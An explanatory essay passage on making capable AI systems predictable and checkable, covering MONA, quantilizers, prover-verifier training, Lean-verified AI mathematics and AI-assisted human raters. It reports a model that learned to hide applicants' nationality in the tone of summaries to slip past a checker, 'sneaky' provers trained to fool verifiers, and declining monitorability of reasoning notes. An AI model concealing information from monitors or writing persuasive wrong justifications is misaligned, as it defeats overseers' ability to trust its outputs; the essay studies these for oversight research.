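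An agent trained this way will almost by definition earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA can produce superhuman agents, because judging a plan is easier than making one. But they say that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with it, since an overseer would have judged it a blunder. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak for its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, except perhaps where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures.

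They also describe ways to make the overseer less restrictive. The overseer could approve only steps that would help her finish the task herself, which is very safe but rules out many steps. She could instead judge how useful a step would be if the agent carried on, or pass the question to a team of researchers or a prediction market. With each change, the agent can learn more, but the overseer understands less about why a step is good and has to trust whoever makes the prediction.

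The three designs keep different things predictable. With the penalty, people can foresee the agent's actions fairly well when no alternative seems much better than the usual one. With the quantilizer, they may not foresee the action, but they know at most how much more often it can occur than it does among people. With MONA, a step may surprise them, but they can still see why it should help, as in Engelbart's example of the architect and the glare from his window. MONA could teach a system to take such a step every time, while a quantilizer could take it only occasionally if people hardly ever do. A quantilizer can, however, choose a common action that works for a reason nobody knows, whereas MONA gives such an action no credit beyond its immediate reward unless the overseer approves it on other grounds.

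### When ordinary words carry something else

Developers who train language models with human feedback often use a penalty like Jacob and colleagues' to keep a model close to the version they started from. Without a penalty, the Diplomacy agents drifted away from human moves. A language model could drift in its wording, but it could also keep writing ordinary English while changing what the English conveys.

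Farquhar and colleagues observed this in an experiment with loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. A second model checked the rewritten text for any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always determined the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

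Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the checker found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply. The model had learnt to pass on the nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but its summary for an English teacher with identical finances included a warning that she had very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

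Either summary would seem unremarkable to a reader, so text can look human and still be a poor guide to what the model is doing. A penalty for departing from human wording might not prevent this. If a person would write each kind of summary half the time, always choosing the one that matches the nationality adds a penalty of only λ × log 2, or about 0.7λ. The model has to pass on only one yes-or-no fact, and there are many ordinary ways to do that.

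The checker may not have caused the hidden code. The researchers once reversed the checker's signal by accident, so that the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it in the tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment had only two steps and used a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so it doesn't show how much a newer model's writing would change with longer training.

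### Ordinary steps in an unusual plan

A long plan can be very unusual even if each step in it is common. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and at each one people are equally likely to choose either of two actions. A person would follow any particular sequence about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰). A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that chooses afresh at each step at most doubles the probability of any action, but if one sequence has the higher-scoring action at every step, the quantilizer follows that sequence every time. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

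One reply is to apply the cap to whole plans. With q = 0.01, the sequence could then occur at most about once in 10,000 attempts. Carey's theory does this by treating an agent's entire way of playing as one action. But the cap then limits unusually good plans just as strictly, and a developer needs examples of people doing the whole task. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and shows that a computer can find the best policy efficiently. The paper generalises a result that assumes independent costs in repeated games, so it may be less reassuring about harm that comes only from a combination of steps.

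A penalty can also cover a whole plan. Each of the 20 doublings adds λ × log 2, for a total of about 14λ, which is the penalty for a single action that people take one time in a million. The agent would then need a large expected gain to follow the sequence. But the Diplomacy version of piKL looks only one turn ahead, so it doesn't add up penalties across a plan.

MONA addresses the objection by removing the incentive to build such a plan. The agent earns reward for the later opportunities a step creates only if the overseer foresaw them. The agent might still carry out a harmful plan it learned some other way, such as in earlier training, or take a series of steps that each deserve approval but do damage together. A developer also has to decide how large a step is. If writing a whole program counts as one step, the overseer may have to judge thousands of choices at once. Farquhar and colleagues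 advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but they concede that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system.

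## Explaining and checking results that nobody could foresee

MONA limits a system to steps whose value an overseer can see in advance. A developer can allow other steps if people can understand or check them afterwards. The system might explain why its choice is better than the one they expected, write out its solution so that they can find any mistakes, or supply a proof that a computer can check.

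### Conforming or explaining

Suppose a robot is searching a collapsed building while its commander tracks it from outside on a map made before the collapse. Rubble blocks the route she expects it to take. The robot could clear some rubble and stay close to that route. It could also take a quicker route through walls that have fallen, but on her map it would seem to be heading for a dead end.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, use this example to show how a robot can choose between conforming and explaining. They give the robot two models of the task, its own and the one the person believes it has. A plan makes sense to the person if it is the cheapest one in her model. When the two models differ, the robot can conform by following a plan close to the one she expects, or it can correct her model until a better plan makes sense to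 her. Their algorithm combines the two by looking for the plan and explanation with the lowest value of

length of the explanation + α × extra cost of the plan

The explanation's length is the number of facts the robot has to correct in the person's model. The extra cost is how much more the plan costs than the robot's best plan, and α sets how much this extra cost matters relative to the explanation's length. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be the best one in the person's model after the corrections.

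In the collapsed building, the route through the rubble needs one correction, because the commander doesn't know that her expected route is blocked. The quicker route needs three, one for the blockage and two for the new openings. If clearing the rubble adds a penalty of 5, the total is 1 + 5α for the route through the rubble and 3 for the quicker route. The robot clears the rubble when α is below 0.4 and takes the quicker route when α is above 0.4. A designer might choose a low α for a robot with a poor radio link, because every correction uses some of the link's capacity.

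Conforming can have significant drawbacks. Chakraborti and colleagues had 27 people judge whether a robot's routes on a series of maps were the best available. The table gives the averages for these routes.

| Plan | Facts to correct | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The plan the person expects | 0 | 16 |

The expected plan cost nearly three times as much as the best one. With these averages, the robot should conform fully only if α is below about 0.13, and it should follow its own best plan if α is above 0.5.

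Participants could give up a few points to see an explanation. They asked for one about as often with the compromise as with the robot's best plan, because both looked wrong on their maps. The compromise therefore shortened the explanation but still surprised people. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of working out the best route oneself.

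In later work by the same group, Zahedi and colleagues describe explanations that show why the behaviour a person expected is impossible. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), also from this group, applies the same balance between communication and behaviour to other measures of how well people can interpret a robot.

If the explanation works, the commander gets an accurate map and a better plan than her own. The method assumes, however, that the robot has an accurate model of her beliefs and that its own model of the world is correct. The second assumption is reasonable for a wall the robot has just driven past. But a program that explains a diagnosis may have made the wrong one, and its explanation would then give people reasons to accept the wrong diagnosis.

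### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful, the AI system alone did better than the person and the system together. People would have done better by agreeing with the system more often, so any explanation that made them agree would have looked helpful.

For a fairer test, they chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative, to do the same for book reviews, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. All the assisted participants saw the system's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the system highlighted the words or phrases that counted most towards its answer. For the law school questions,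 a researcher wrote a justification of at most two sentences.

People alone were right about 82 per cent of beer reviews, and the system alone about 84 per cent. People who saw the system's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, so the pair was complementary. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time, which is not a significant difference. The other two tasks also showed complementarity and no significant benefit from explanations.

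The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the system was right, but on two of the three tasks they made people less accurate when it was wrong. For example, if an explanation added 2 points of accuracy on the 84 per cent of reviews that the system gets right and removed 10 points on the other 16 per cent, the overall loss of 1.6 points would nearly cancel the gain of about 1.7.

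Book reviews were the exception, where explaining the system's answer raised people's accuracy by 5 per cent when that answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of the system's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have caught a few and learnt to be wary.

The researchers also tried a more careful kind of explanation, which gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. People who doubt an answer still have to find the right one. Explanations selected by a human expert didn't improve accuracy either, but on beer reviews, 70 per cent of the participants who saw them found the system's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

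The system in this experiment could only highlight words in a review. The problem is worse with a language model, which can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. Chenglei Si and colleagues summarized their finding in the title of a 2024 paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*.

An explanation helps people catch a mistake only if it looks worse when the answer is wrong. Nothing in ordinary training makes this happen.

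### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train directly for legibility. They used a large language model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems with known answers, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge the solutions. The smaller model stood in for a person who can't solve everything the larger one can.

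They wanted two properties. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those that a prover of the same kind wrote in order to deceive it. Training went in rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions, some of them wrong.
2. The researchers train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
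3. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role it earns reward for incorrect ones that do.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, train a fresh verifier, and start the next round.

The reward depends on how far a solution's score lies above the average for that problem. If it lies 0.8 above, a correct solution earns 0.8 in the helpful role and loses 0.8 in the sneaky role, and an incorrect solution does the opposite. A solution with an average score or lower loses 1 point in either role. The helpful prover can therefore lose more for an unconvincing solution than for a convincing wrong one, but training went less well with a version of the reward that put correctness first.

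In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9, but then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. Anyone who knows the multiplication table can spot that error. After the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the first should have used 3 instead of 5, which a hurried reader can see only by going back to the question.

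When a trick like this fooled the verifier, the next verifier trained on examples of it. The sneaky prover then had to find a new trick, which took longer as the rounds went on. The helpful prover learnt to set out its steps in a way that the stricter verifiers accepted.

To test whether this helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. For comparison, they trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

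With the helpful prover, contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as they judged those of the original model, which had learnt from human-written mathematics, and the prover solved many more problems than that model. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put it at 60 per cent of problems solved, compared with 80 per cent when training for correctness alone.

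The verifier's size affected whether training worked. It worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth as much, training was unstable, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check the solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. If a person is as weak relative to the prover as the smallest verifier was, the method may not produce anything she can check.

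The evidence on human checkers is also narrow. It comes from easy problems with standard solutions, and people had less than a minute for each. The finding that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws. The method also needs known answers for training. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legible writing would carry over to questions without known answers, but they didn't test this.

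In debate, a related approach, two advisers argue for different answers and a judge decides. In the studies that Kirchner and colleagues review, debates between people didn't help judges who had little time, but debates between language models did help non-expert judges. Those studies mostly used questions about a story, and the debaters' advantage was that they could quote from the text. A prover's advantage is that it is more capable than its verifier, which is closer to the club player's situation with Leela.

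### Solving first and writing up afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that training for legibility reduced accuracy partly because the prover had to solve the problem in the same text that the verifier checked. They suggested training one model to find the answer and another to turn its rough work into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee built such a system from smaller models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions without changing the answers. A sneaky translator again produced arguments for wrong answers. The table shows what share of 1,024 school mathematics problems each system solved.

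| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover that solves and explains | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the tax nearly disappeared. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single prover's lack of a chance to reason before writing its proof could also have lowered its score.

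A translator that keeps every answer also keeps the wrong ones, which here made up 43 per cent. To allow for this, Kim and Lee train the translator with a reward for a convincing text if the solver was right and a penalty if it was wrong, so a wrong answer should end up with a weak justification. They report that the texts became shorter and better structured, but they didn't ask people to judge them, so it is still unknown whether a person can follow the translations.

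Because the work is divided, the translation that lets a reader check the answer may not describe how the solver found it. This hardly matters for Shawna's father, because any valid way of reaching 45 will do. It matters more when a model acts on its own, for example by changing files on a company's computers, because the developer wants to know what the model was trying to do and a justification written afterwards may not reveal that.

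Developers therefore also read the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. They use "monitorability" to mean how useful these notes are for detecting mistakes and misbehaviour. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, reports reduced monitorability. A model can thus become harder to oversee in this way even as its results improve.

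Training a model to write readable notes is a risky remedy. Kirchner and colleagues warn that it might lower accuracy and make a model more likely to hide its intentions. The model that passed on applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries had learnt something similar, since its text was easy to read but still concealed what mattered.

### What a formal proof certifies

In mathematics, people can sometimes verify a result without foreseeing its proof or being able to follow it. A proof assistant such as Lean lets an author write a theorem and its proof as computer code. A program then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem holds as written, whether the author was a person or a language model.

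Such checks became important to AI research in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described ten research-level problems on which the company had tried an internal model, and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, the company published solutions to ten long-standing problems with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no instances of "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a step they haven't proved yet.

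On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them produced by a model it hasn't named or released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including one that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. That would be a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

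OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, so the 372 are about 9 per cent of the problems the model tried. It would have been very hard to predict which ones these would be. This unpredictability does little harm with a proof checker, because a failed attempt doesn't pass and the user can discard it without having understood it.

But most of the manuscripts don't have this protection. According to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, OpenAI says that 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or about 42 per cent, have Lean proofs of their main results. People have to check the other 419. By 8 October, OpenAI had removed three papers because of a sign error, which a check of every step would catch. Two days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 14 others that had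 needed repairs, though they add that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

Even when a Lean proof is complete, a person still has to check whether the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians wanted. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many numbers p for which p is prime and p + 2 is prime. Nobody had proved it for well over a century after mathematicians first posed it. If the author of the Lean file wrote "or" instead of "and", the statement would follow at once from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, but it would not prove the twin prime conjecture.

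Checking a statement is far less work than checking its proof, since the statement may be a few lines long and the proof hundreds of pages. Checking the statement can still require an expert, because it may depend on long definitions that someone also had to translate into code. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

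Without formal checking, experts have to read the manuscripts, which vary in readability. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The article also reports that ChatGPT, when asked about the release, described at least one of the high-profile results as a "serious hallucination". This is weak evidence either way, because a language model's opinion of a proof is less reliable than Lean's check.

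Other mathematicians could follow at least part of what they read. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in the solutions to two very different problems. He was "stunned", but he recognised the trick at once.

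### Knowing that a theorem is true and being able to use it

A mathematician can cite a verified theorem without understanding its proof, but she usually needs the method to solve a related problem. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports the complaint that mathematicians may be unable to build on the new results because they don't know how the model reached them. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts, and only those ten came with a condensed summary of the model's attempts.

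The complaint applies more strongly to some results than to others. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21 per cent. A counterexample is a single case that disproves a general claim, and knowing the case and seeing that it works can be enough. Most of the others are general proofs, where the ideas in the argument may matter more than the answer.

Mathematicians had raised a similar worry before this release, after OpenAI announced in September that a model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The article also quotes Alex Kontorovich of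 Rutgers University, who wrote that the October result on the Riemann zeta function would have earned a human author "an instant Fields Medal". These reactions are compatible, because a theorem can answer an important question and still teach people little.

A Lean proof lets a person rely on a result far beyond her own ability, and it does this better than any explanation. But it doesn't equip her to continue from that result, as the club player needed to do after Leela's move. Prover-verifier training aims to produce readable text but can't guarantee that the answer is right. A formal proof would therefore go well with a readable manuscript, since the proof would provide certainty and the manuscript would explain the ideas.

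### Judging work that has no proof

Most work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Nobody can formally prove that a chatbot's answer was honest or that a plan for tidying a kitchen is safe. In such cases people have to use their judgement, which developers hope AI assistance will improve.

Shi and colleagues tested this hope on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Raters had to decide, for example, whether a model was lying, whether an agent's plan was dangerous, or whether a factual claim was true. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three raters for each question.

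Without assistance, the raters answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered 65.3 per cent correctly, but often different ones. Only the raters were right on 12.7 per cent of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always chose the right answer when either had it would score 78.0 per cent. As in the example with 100 cases, the difficulty is knowing which answer to trust. To beat Sonnet, a person choosing between the two answers would have to choose correctly on about 55 per cent of the questions where only one was right.

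People also added something that a second model didn't, because their errors were less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60).

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The researchers put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage blind agreement. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The table compares assisted raters with unassisted ones.

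| | Three possible answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% to 61.7% | 62.5% to 64.5% |
| Questions the model alone got wrong | 36.7% to 20.6% | 36.2% to 21.8% |
| Questions the model alone got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Assistance made raters more accurate where the model was already right and much less accurate where it was wrong. With Sonnet's three answers, they lost about 5.6 points of overall accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong and gained 4.8 on the rest, so the total hardly changed. With Gemini's smaller questions, they lost 5.3 and gained 7.3. The total rose, but a developer who already has Gemini's answers needs people mainly for the cases it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with highlighted words. It recurred here even though the models were far more capable and the interfaces were meant to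 prevent it.

The details suggest why. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time in a test of detecting lies, and 16 per cent in a test of emotional understanding. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons alone may have misled them. In a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the smaller questions itself, so the raters were mostly approving its work instead of contributing their own.

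The results on dangerous plans are the most worrying for oversight. Unassisted raters recognised 89.7 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2 per cent for raters helped by Sonnet and 84.9 per cent for those helped by Gemini. Both assisted groups were better at approving safe plans, so a developer who looked only at the average could miss the decline.

Results varied widely between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but Sonnet's answers lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions. Part of that loss probably occurred because the assistant couldn't search the web for those questions, while the comparison model could. The researchers also compared groups without establishing that assistance caused the differences, so the exact sizes are less certain than the general pattern.

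Another way to use the raters is to let a program choose between their answer and the model's. Shi and colleagues tried this in 260 configurations, half of them with assisted raters, using signals such as how confident the raters and the model were. Even with the best rule for each configuration, the result was on average 0.3 points below the better of the two. When the model is confident but wrong, the rules keep its answer and discard the human correction.

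It is more promising to give people material they can check without telling them what to conclude. Shi and colleagues cite work by Rishub Jain and others in which raters relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. They also suggest asking raters for their own judgement before showing them any advice. A rater who has written down that a plan is dangerous at least has a reason to look again when the model calls it safe.

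## Teaching people what the system knows

A formal proof lets a mathematician rely on one theorem, and good advice may help a rater with one question, but neither necessarily prepares them for the next. If people learnt some of what the system knows, they could foresee results that used to surprise them and reach some of those results alone. Penalties and caps make a system easier to predict by limiting what it does. Teaching could have the same effect without making the system less capable.

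How much a person can learn from a system depends partly on how far ahead of them it is. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. A chess idea from AlphaZero might be in that zone for a grandmaster but far beyond it for a club player.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. AlphaZero learnt only by playing against itself. Its network turns each position into long lists of numbers, and a search compares possible continuations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in those numbers, described by another list, v. Multiplying each entry of v by the matching number for a position and adding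 the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find v, they compared a continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones from its search. If z⁺ₜ stands for the network's numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a worse one, v has to satisfy

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The preferred line must therefore contain at least as much of the concept throughout. For ideas that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. The method also pushes most entries of v to zero, to leave out irrelevant information. The researchers searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, since these probably involve something it learnt late in training.

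Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters. The first tested whether another program could learn the concept. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the final version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it to copy the final version's moves in some of those positions, then tested it on others. Training the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

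The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games into the network, and kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced v more accurately than those from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters. Passing the second filter is evidence that a concept is unusual in human games, but it can't show that no player has ever had the idea.

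### Four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

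| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's last score as 7 of 15, but the stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16.)

A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move in a new position has also predicted it. The rise from 25 to 46 per cent therefore suggests that the players became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves as well as at solving the puzzles.

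One concept involved provoking a small weakness for later use. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop to attack a knight, which invited Black to push a pawn. It then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The seemingly wasted move lets White later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if Black's pawn has not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

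The evidence that the players learnt the particular concepts is weaker than the table suggests. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, but that pattern of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. Schut and colleagues also describe no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, although their test on programs included students trained on random positions. The players may therefore have learnt only to look for stranger moves. The researchers, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it.

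The scores could also understate what the players understood, because in the last stage they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that familiar strategies still guided the players' decisions.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from many more players over a longer period. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning:

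decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 49, the player's move scores 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. They rated a game as more novel the sooner that move came.

The quality of Go players' decisions changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier. Before 2016, the first move to depart from known sequences scored about 0.61 points lower on average than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.09 points.

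The timing alone can't establish that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, describes better evidence from a natural experiment on Korean players. Players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while those serving in the army, who had no access, did not. The review also reports that younger professionals gained considerably more than older ones.

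### Understanding or memorising

The players might have memorised the programs' moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They excluded every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The quality of the remaining moves still rose.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence with no precedent in the records, yet quality also rose in moves 21 to 50.
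- They examined replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommended line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that moves copied from such games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These results make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, and the researchers claim no more than that. But players may have learned rules without understanding them. For example, a player could learn that an early invasion of the corner usually works and apply this rule in unfamiliar positions without knowing why it works. Her moves would still improve in all these tests.

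The change in openings also looks smaller over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in the distribution of opening moves. This doesn't contradict the Korean evidence or the rise in decision quality, because Beheim concentrated on the first two moves, where there is little room for a new idea. But it is evidence against the claim that AI revolutionized every part of Go.

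A laboratory experiment gives clearer evidence that people can learn a general strategy from a machine. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), 1,155 people chose paths through networks whose links added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid such losses, but a program found the strategy within minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

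The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were programs. Players in later generations chose someone from the previous generation to watch, copied that player's moves and then tried the same networks themselves. They could see each candidate's score but not whether the candidate was a person or a program.

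Only one of the 600 players in the all-human groups discovered the strategy. In the groups that started with programs, people learnt it from the programs, and nine of the 15 groups kept it in every later generation. Between 30 and 50 per cent of players in each of those generations could also describe it in writing. Every network was new, so players couldn't have succeeded by memorising particular paths. But these groups' advantage over the all-human groups shrank from about 405 points in the first generation after the programs to about 229 in the last, so people passed the strategy on imperfectly.

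Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's strategy can become part of human culture if people seldom find it themselves, can learn it easily and can recognise that it works better. The strategy they studied can be explained in one sentence, but much of what advanced systems have learned may be harder to explain. Their counterexample is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level but hasn't yet given biologists comparable new intuitions.

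Learning from a system can also reduce complementarity. In the example where a person is right on 80 cases out of 100 and the system on 90, choosing perfectly between their answers would give 98. If she learns to answer exactly as the system does, her own score rises from 80 to 90, but the best score from choosing between their answers falls from 98 to 90. She is more capable and can predict the system more easily, but she can no longer catch its mistakes. Something similar may be happening in Go. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of a superhuman program much more often since 2017. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now replicate AI moves rather than develop their own styles.

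### Teachers that model the student

The grandmasters had to work out AlphaZero's ideas from examples, and AlphaZero couldn't ask why they had preferred other moves. A teacher that knows what a student believes can correct that student's particular mistake. Collins and colleagues give the example of WatChat, a system that helps programmers when their code does something they didn't expect.

WatChat treats a programmer's surprise at a program's behavior as evidence about her mental model of the programming language. It searches altered versions of the language's rules, each representing a possible misconception, for one under which the program would have done what she expected. It then explains how that version differs from the real rules.

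For example, in JavaScript, "2" − 1 gives 1, but "2" + 1 gives "21". The quotation marks mean that the 2 is text. A programmer who expected 3 probably thinks that a plus sign turns text into a number, as a minus sign does. WatChat could explain that a plus sign next to text joins the two items instead. A programmer who expected an error message wrongly believes that JavaScript refuses to combine text with numbers, so she needs a different explanation. Once the first programmer knows the right rule, she can also predict that "10" + 5 gives "105".

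The robot in the collapsed building corrected its commander's map in a similar way, but its designers had given it a model of what she believed. WatChat has to infer the user's mistaken belief from their question. It can do this because JavaScript has exact rules, and WatChat's designers can represent common misconceptions as changes to those rules. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for how a large language model behaves.

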